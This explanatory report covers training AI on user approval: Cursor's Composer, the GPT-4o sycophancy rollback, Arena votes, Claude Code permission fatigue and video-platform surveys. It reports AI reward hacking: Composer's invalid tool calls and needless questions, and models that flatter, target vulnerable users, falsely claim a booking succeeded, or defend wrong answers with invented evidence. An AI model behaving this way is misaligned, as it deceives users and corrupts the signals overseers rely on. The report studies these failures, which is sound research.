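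Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks, such as reading files, running commands and editing several parts of a project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of *tokens* (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious regressions, and releases it if the results are good. In a live comparison, this training produced the following changes:

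| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the project | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The training also rewarded two behaviours that Cursor did not want. In one, Composer began making invalid tool calls, such as garbled commands to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained invalid calls, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting these calls as failures.

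Composer could also avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing any, which was harder to recognise as a fault. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit loses 1, and a question earns nothing. An edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking scores better even when the request is clear. Cursor changed the reward after the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Meta's thumbs-up model, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions.

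Neither behaviour depends on careless users. Both came from Cursor's rules for turning sessions into rewards, so they fit the corrupt-reward model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training than in simulation, because real users want to get things done and are less forgiving. This is reasonable for faults that users notice. But an attentive user might have taken each question for diligence, and Cursor discovered that there were too many by monitoring the editing rate.

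Inattention seems most likely to matter when the measure is whether users keep an AI model's edits. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define Cursor's "Keep Rate" as the share of the agent's code changes that remain in a user's project after fixed intervals. This is better evidence than initial acceptance, because bugs have time to appear. But code stays in place unless someone removes it, just as autoplay continues unless someone stops it. Suppose users check 80 of 100 edits, keep 70 of those, and never reopen the files containing the other 20. The Keep Rate is 90%, although users have checked and approved only 70 edits. Edits to rarely opened files would therefore have a higher Keep Rate than equally good edits to a page that everyone uses.

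The 2.28% rise could therefore have several causes. Composer may have written better code, or it may have made more of its edits where nobody looked. An agent that attempts only safe edits would also score higher, which is one reason the clarifying questions mattered. The fall in dissatisfied messages supports the idea that the code improved, but people don't complain about code they haven't read. Cursor also uses a language model to judge whether users' replies show satisfaction. Heule and Katz call moving on to the next feature a strong sign of success, but a programmer who trusts the agent too much also moves on.

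Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work alone for hours, because users will judge a finished result instead of single edits. This holds if users examine the result, but someone who returns to forty changed files may check less of each one than someone who watched the changes appear, and a single approval will then cover all forty.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

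On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is

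$$R = r_{\text{primary}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

the honest answer wins as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and flattery wins above that. OpenAI has not published its weights or measured how much of the shift came from the thumbs data. It also mentioned that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

The checks before release mostly missed the problem. The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

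This case doesn't show inattention, because flattery works on people who read the answer, and a user who skims it may miss the compliment. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up recorded what people wanted at that moment, but the company had treated it as evidence of more lasting value.

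Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer some updates to volunteers first. It also said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it still described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

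It is less clear whether return visits would be a better guide than thumbs. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplished what they came for. It also described daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign of usefulness. But according to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the version of the April update that did best in user tests won because people came back more often. If so, return visits favoured the same flattering model as the thumbs did, a model that OpenAI's team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned against.

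Thumbs data in the April update also cannot explain everything. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, reports that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some users stayed loyal to GPT-4o long after OpenAI withdrew the April update. When the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, many protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. Deliberately choosing an older model and defending it in public is much stronger evidence of endorsement than a thumbs-up, but it does not show whether the model was good for these users.

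### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training relies on user approval alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give the ratings. In each round, they trained the model on the ratings from its latest conversations, and they continued until the ratings stopped improving.

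In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and behave properly with everyone else. It could tell them apart because each conversation began with a description of the user, which made the vulnerable ones seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

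This kind of behaviour is hard to see in averages. If harmful encouragement raises approval among the targeted 2% of users from 30% to 90%, overall approval rises by only 1.2 percentage points, which looks like a modest improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted these users.

The simulated users in the therapy experiments read every reply, so the results concern susceptibility to flattery and encouragement, not inattention. A model might learn to target careless users in the same way. If some programmers accept everything and their messages reveal this, training on acceptance could teach an agent to do worse work for them than for colleagues who check. Nobody has tested this, but it requires only that carelessness affects the reward and can be inferred from the conversation.

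In another setting, which comes closer to inattention, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Users approved this false report because they could not see the error, not because they were careless, but their approval leaves the same record as approval by someone who could have checked and didn't.

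Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations before training. This often reduced harm, and it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot began to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

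Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training on such ratings can do, not how often real people give them. The booking results also show a limit of surveying users later. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will discover the chatbot's lie and could report it in a delayed survey. But a traveller whom the chatbot talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking tool had failed, and could report that the advice was helpful.

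## Approvals and ratings given with little attention

Developers also ask people for judgements directly. Visitors to a leaderboard site choose the better of two answers, paid raters mark answers as right or wrong, and programmers allow or refuse an AI agent's next command. Like thumbs-up data and accepted code edits, these judgements don't record how much the person read before clicking.

### How votes become a leaderboard score

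The best-known public vote takes place on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and chooses the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for turning paired comparisons into scores. The formula has the same form as the one for Meta's preference model, but on a different scale. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A wins is

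$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. The site calculates the ratings that best fit all its recorded votes.

Random votes, like sleeping viewers spread evenly across videos, shrink a lead but on average do not reverse it. If 10% of voters click left or right at random, a model that would otherwise win 64% of its votes wins $0.9 \times 64\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 62.6\%$, and its lead falls from 100 rating points to about 90. Chance can still reverse the order of two models that are only a few points apart.

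In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested this on 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models. They treated the original votes as correct, replaced a share of them with random ones to imitate apathetic voters, and recalculated the rankings. The table shows the ranks of the three models they followed.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
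|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down, which looks like chance. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, so a few changed votes could move them. The full site had collected about two million votes by October 2024, and random errors should matter less in a set that large. Nobody knows the real share of apathetic votes. Zhao and colleagues suspect it is significant, because the site attracts people with free access to models and gives them no reward for voting carefully.

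*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. However, the researchers used an algorithm to search for the most influential votes, and careless voting would be unlikely to affect exactly those two.

Some evidence suggests that voters have not become less attentive over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. If voters had paid less and less attention, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner would have drifted towards one half, but it stayed flat in 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose among returning voters. Chen and colleagues conclude that people expected more or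 noticed more flaws. Their test can detect only changes in attention, so it would miss a steady level of carelessness.

### Length, formatting and reading

Random votes favour no model. A voter who glances at two answers and picks the one that looks more thorough can do more harm, because this error always favours longer answers. If two models are equally good but one always writes more, and 10% of voters choose by length alone, the wordier model wins 55% of the votes. That gives it a lead of about 35 Elo points, and collecting more votes will not remove it.

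Voters tend to choose longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared language models that AI agents had trained, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share was 57% when the answers were of similar length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. But Huang and colleagues had already discarded votes from people who had not had time to read both answers, so skimming is not the only explanation. Some short answers were probably inadequate. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 after its agent retrained it using the votes, and the model's gap to a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35, even after an adjustment for length and formatting.

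Formatting gives a better clue about whether voters read the answers, because they can see bold text at a glance but have to read to notice varied vocabulary. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose when it had more of a feature than its rival, by one standard deviation of the differences between paired answers.

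| Feature | Vote after one question | Vote after a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Varied vocabulary | +16.2% | +13.7% |

One interpretation is that people who spend longer with the models rely less on appearance. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and the number of questions doesn't show how carefully anyone read.

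Appearance can also hide mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Asking for separate scores on accuracy and other qualities improved language models' judgements but made no significant difference to crowd workers' judgements. This suggests that reminding people about accuracy is not enough if they cannot or do not check the facts.

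Leaderboards can adjust for style when they calculate ratings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. Their measure of the difference in length is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B},$$

so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33), while 520 against 500 counts as a tiny one (0.02). The calculation estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and removes that advantage from the ratings. Length mattered most. After the adjustment GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

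This adjustment does not separate careless votes from careful ones, because it treats a skimmer impressed by length the same as a reader who wanted a complete answer. On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw ranking with each of the seven capability tests they used. The differences could all be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

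### What leaderboards do about careless votes

Many safeguards target bots. Arena's include Google's reCAPTCHA test and a limit on votes from each internet address, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues got past the bot checks with a program that submitted 100 votes, all ties to avoid distorting the rankings. A careless human voter would also pass these checks.

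Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a more relevant filter. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. This can identify someone who clicks at random a hundred times, but not someone who votes only once, because a single vote doesn't form a pattern.

In May 2026 Arena also began correcting for an advantage it had found for the model on the left. The advantage appeared in comparisons that Arena had inserted into ordinary chats. These users had come to talk to one model, not to judge two, so some may have clicked the first answer to get on with their conversation. On Compar:IA the left-hand model won 49.94% of the votes, which shows no advantage for the left, but random clicking would also produce an even split.

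*RSI Arena* checked directly whether voters were paying attention in two ways. The first was a reading-time filter, which, together with the removal of other noisy votes, excluded 394 of 1,685 votes in the first round. The second was a set of comparisons in which one answer was off-topic, and voters chose correctly in 100 of 102. An off-topic answer is obvious from its first line, so this result shows that voters looked at the answers, but not that they would have noticed an error further down, such as a wrong date.

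Another approach is to give voters a reason to care. In the leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), the interface encourages people to continue their conversation with the model they voted for. A careless vote then has a small downside for the voter, who may end up with the worse assistant.

Arena also waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), and now shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. These precautions deal only with chance errors. For two equally good models, 1,000 votes give a margin of error of about three percentage points, or roughly 20 rating points.

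### Paid raters with a time limit

Paying raters gives them a reason to read, but they may still disagree. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who cared about the subject, gave them unlimited time, and asked them to rate answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across different qualities and pairs of models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A company that dismissed raters for disagreeing with their colleagues could therefore lose careful raters as well as careless ones.

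Working time is a more direct check of attention. In *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), crowd workers classified the options in proposals that online organisations had put to a vote. The researchers flagged anyone who finished a ten-minute task in less than five minutes or spent under 20 seconds on a relatively long proposal. Removing the six flagged workers did not change the result. This check would miss a rater who pasted the task into a chatbot, waited a few minutes and submitted its answer. Comparing raters with one another might miss this too, since the chatbot's answers could match those of careful raters or of others using the same chatbot.

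Even honest raters can run out of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how people with limited time judge a model's work after it has been trained on human approval. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the reward-model training described earlier.

In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people on the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to search for the relevant part. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to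 decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

Each group judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Wen and colleagues compared three versions of the training:

| Task | Source of the training reward | Evaluator error before | Evaluator error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements made without a time limit | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% |
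| Programming | Two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the training, but the models were barely more accurate. In the first case, the evaluators did worse than chance. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. The students wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and the training reward was designed to imitate this.

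The time limits stayed the same throughout, so the increase in errors came from changes in the answers. The limits may have made those changes harder to detect, but the study had no group with unlimited time to measure how much. The largest increase followed training on untimed judgements, so careful training data did not prevent the problem. The evaluators had a financial reason to be right, so their errors are better evidence that the work was hard to check than that they didn't care. The models were small ones from 2023, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

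### Evaluators who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for people who cannot see everything a model does. One example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 1 to the user and a failed one −1. When the user sees nothing unusual in the log, they believe there is an 80% chance of success, and so value the result at $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$.

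| What the assistant does | True value | User's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the software quietly | 1 | 0.6 |
| Installs it and fills the log with proof | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fails and shows the error | −1 | −1 |
| Fails and hides the error | −1 | 0.6 |

Training on the user's estimates rewards the assistant for hiding failures, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. It also rewards the assistant for cluttering the log with proof, which makes the assistant look good but leaves the user worse off. They call this *overjustification*.

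They prove that whenever training on partial observations leads to a policy (a way of behaving) that is worse than the best one, at least one of these two problems is present. The proof assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observation. Let $J$ be the average true value of a policy, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value that the human estimates. The human overestimates some outcomes, by an average of $E^+$, and underestimates others, by an average of $E^-$, so

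$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Training finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. If this policy has a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, it must have a higher $E^+ - E^-$ to make up the difference. Either the human overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification.

As with the false booking reports, raters who don't check an answer can give it the same approval as raters who can't check it. If a rater reads only the first paragraph of each answer, two answers with the same first paragraph get the same score, however much the rest differs, so training favours good first paragraphs. A rater who reads nothing gives every answer the same expected score, which provides no information about quality for training.

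The first of two differences between not looking and being unable to see is that a skimmer sometimes looks. If the user in the example opens the full log half the time and scores a hidden failure at −1 on finding it, hiding the failure still gets an average score of −0.2, compared with −1 for admitting it. Admitting the failure would score higher on average only if the user scored a discovered cover-up below −2.6.

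The other difference is that a developer knows which messages an interface hides, but usually has no record of which paragraphs a rater skipped. This matters because Lang and colleagues show that a training method can sometimes recover a person's true preferences if it has an accurate model of what the person saw and believed. To use such a method when raters skim, the developer would need something like a measurement of reading time for each part of an answer.

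### Permission requests from AI agents

Coding agents ask for many more judgements than a leaderboard does. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can ask for approval before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

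A high approval rate does not prove fatigue. Let $u$ be the share of requests that users approve without reading, and $g$ the share of requests that deserve approval. If users judge correctly whenever they do read, the approval rate is

$$u + (1-u)g.$$

An approval rate alone doesn't show how many requests users read or how many were bad. The rate is 97% if users read every request, reject the bad ones, and 97% of requests are fine. It is also 97% if 30% of requests are bad but users read only a tenth of them and approve the rest unread, since $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.97$.

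Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. This shows that they are willing to say no, but people have more opinions about a plan than about a command that lists files, and they may reject a reasonable plan just to change one step. One would therefore expect even careful users to reject a smaller share of commands than of plans.

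The 97% also leaves out approvals that users have automated. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Turning on automatic approval is one decision about a setting, like leaving autoplay on, so a log that counted every command in such a session as approved would include many that nobody had judged.

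A *seeded test* can help distinguish approvals of good requests from approvals given without reading, by inserting a request that any attentive person should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not what for. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

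This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it probably overstates the problem in real use. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and some may have read the command without recognising the danger. The fall during long sessions is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for earlier and later requests come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

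The result still gives a rough idea of how much information an approval contains. The testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If they approved safe ones 97% of the time, the difference, which is the quantity $J$ from the earlier discussion of faulty checkers, is about 0.11. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous. Before anyone clicks, a command has a 99% chance of being safe, and after an approval the chance is

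$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.97}{0.99 \times 0.97 + 0.01 \times 0.864} \approx 99.1\%.$$

The click has added almost nothing. A developer that used such approvals as training labels would mostly be recording that the agent had asked.

Reading time is easier to collect, because the software can log how long each request stays on the screen. Someone who approves a 40-line script in half a second has not read it. A short delay is fine for a two-word command, however, and a long one is harder to interpret because the person may have been doing something else. Combining reading time with seeded requests would work better than using either alone. A company could insert a few harmless seeded requests, compare the refusal rates after one, five and twenty seconds, and estimate how long a real review takes for commands of different lengths. It could then discount faster approvals in the rest of its logs.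 It would have to keep such tests rare, because users who expect them may read more carefully than usual or lose patience with the product.

### When skimming is reasonable

Approving commands without reading them can be a sensible use of time. Suppose reviewing a command takes ten seconds, one command in 1,000 causes a problem, and the problem takes an hour to fix. Skipping the review adds an average of 3.6 seconds of repair time per command, which is less than the review takes. If the same mistake would delete a customer database and take 100 hours to fix, the average rises to six minutes, and reading every command is well worthwhile.

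Some users seem to make this distinction. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the automated check handle approvals for all his own coding but looks at each action himself when he has Claude Code review a colleague's work. An agent may also earn trust. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt more often when something looks wrong, although The Decoder described the increase in interruptions as modest. People who watch the work and step in when necessary may be supervising it better than people who click through every request.

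This is a defence of the users, but it doesn't make their clicks better evidence. Lang and colleagues note that a person who knew exactly how a system behaves, and reasoned perfectly, could give it the right average score without watching it. An experienced user's approval is a little like that, because it reflects the agent's record over hundreds of earlier commands. It can be a fair judgement of the agent and still contain no information about the command on the screen. The record can also go out of date. If an update makes the agent more error-prone, users who trusted the old version will keep approving at the same rate until something breaks.

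## Asking people whether it was worth their time

Services can also ask people what they thought of a video, and several large platforms have used the answers to improve their recommendations. Surveys are less useful for viewers who are asleep when the question appears, because they won't answer it and the usual statistical corrections for missing answers don't account for them.

### From a few answers to a score for every play

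Asking after every play would annoy people, so services ask about a small sample and train a model to predict the other answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's survey. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears during about 0.5% of views, with the options "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". People click on fewer than 2% of these questions, so the company gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000.

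From such answers a model can learn which people tend to be satisfied with which videos, and then predict an answer for any video the service might show. TikTok adds these predictions directly to its ranking score. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula as

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i + \text{other predictions}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the person would give a particular answer, such as "I don't like it", and $w_i$ is that answer's weight in the ranking. The other predictions cover behaviour such as likes and follows.

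There are more than 10,000 views for every survey answer, so a model trained on both together would learn very little from the answers. Li and colleagues therefore train a small, separate part of Kuaishou's model on the answers alone. They also add a training term that pushes the main model to rank videos people found satisfying above videos they didn't. Unlike TikTok, Kuaishou ranks videos using only the main model's output, without the predicted answers, so the survey affects recommendations only through training.

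Predictions of survey answers are weak for any single play. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. A weak prediction can still improve billions of recommendations, as long as its errors don't consistently favour one kind of video.

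### Valued watch time at YouTube

YouTube changed its recommendations again in 2016, four years after it adopted watch time. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the change was meant to "focus on satisfaction", which the company measured partly with viewer surveys. In his 2021 post, Goodrow described a measure called "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give four or five. It also asks them why they rated it high or low. A model then predicts ratings for everyone else.

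YouTube tests the model by comparing its predictions with survey answers it kept out of training. This is a sensible check, but all of those answers come from people who respond to surveys, so it can't show how wrong the model is about people who never do.

A high rating also doesn't show that the person saw the whole video. Suppose someone falls asleep 20 minutes into a 50-minute documentary and later gives it five stars. If YouTube counts all the logged time, as its description suggests, it records 50 valued minutes, including the 30 that the person slept through.

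YouTube still presents satisfaction as a goal. In 2025, Search Engine Journal quoted Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, as saying that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Beaupré also told PPC Land that viewers had complained in surveys about seeing the same recommendation too often, and that YouTube had tested hard limits on repeats. Logs would not reliably reveal this complaint, because people can ignore a recommendation for many reasons. Beaupré said the weight of each signal varies between people and over time for the same person, so there is no single figure for how much satisfaction counts relative to minutes played.

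### Meta's interest survey

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta converts the answers to yes or no for training. Meta compared the resulting model with its earlier rules for inferring interest.

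| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all judgements that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The earlier rules were worse than they look. Let $m$ be the share of videos that people rated as a match, $R$ the recall and $Q$ the precision. The rules miss $m(1-R)$ of the videos and wrongly accept $mR(1-Q)/Q$, so

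$$1-\text{accuracy} = m\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-Q}{Q}\right].$$

Both columns of the table give an $m$ of about 0.39. If Meta had assumed that no video matched anyone's interests, it would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than its rules were. Behaviour may still contain useful information about interest, since the survey model also uses it, but Meta's rules captured very little of that information.

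The survey model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what a person will do. Among people who answer surveys, finishing a video probably goes with being interested in it, so the survey model would learn to predict interest when the main model predicts completion. If a video often plays to the end because its viewers are asleep, the survey model could wrongly predict that they found it interesting. Meta's post reports no test of this.

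### Ranking by what people say they want

Even people who are wide awake may engage with posts they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for this among 806 US users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets shuffled together. They described the emotions in each tweet and their own reaction, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

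The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. But the participants only slightly preferred the tweets it selected to those in the chronological feed, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed.

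Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement timeline. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

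Nobody used this third timeline. The researchers chose its tweets afterwards using people's real answers, whereas a platform would have to rely on weak predictions. The preprint *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports that the two original sets shared 2.35 tweets on average, which left only about 18 different tweets to choose from. A platform has a far larger pool, so the effect could be larger or smaller in practice. The study also paid people to consider every tweet, so it measured the gap between engagement and stated preference among people who were supposed to be paying attention.

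### Live tests and who answers

Several companies have changed what real users see and then asked them for their opinion. Meta ran its test on more than 10 million people. Li and colleagues ran theirs for a week in two parts of Kuaishou's app, and Yu and colleagues reported the effect of launching TikTok's survey model.

| Company | Change in survey answers | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
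| Kuaishou | Satisfied +0.93% and +0.53%, dissatisfied −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |
| TikTok | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |

These results are better evidence that people liked the changes than a rise in watch time alone would be. But Kuaishou and Meta apparently judged their models partly with the same kind of question used to train them, so some of the gain could come from choosing videos that attract polite answers. Opinions of a whole service are harder to shift. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe agreed that most ranking changes have effects too small to detect reliably in general satisfaction surveys.

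Optional surveys can also mislead in a randomised test. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that a change to a product can affect both how people feel and whether they respond. The people who answer may therefore differ between the two groups, even though random assignment made the full groups comparable.

Sleep could produce this error. Suppose half of a service's viewers are satisfied and everyone awake is equally likely to answer the survey. A new ranking makes nobody more satisfied, but it puts a tenth of the viewers to sleep, all of them bored and dissatisfied. The satisfied viewers now make up 50 of every 90 who could answer, so reported satisfaction rises from 50% to 56%.

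If fewer than 1% of potential respondents dropped out in this way, that would be enough to produce a rise as small as Kuaishou's 0.93%. There is no sign that this happened, and people probably doze off less over a feed of short videos than over a six-hour documentary. A company could check by comparing response rates between the two groups, particularly late at night.

### How missing answers hide the sleepers

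Surveys inside a product reach people while they are using it, which *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) counts as an advantage. This is their main weakness for measuring unattended play, because only people who are paying some attention answer them.

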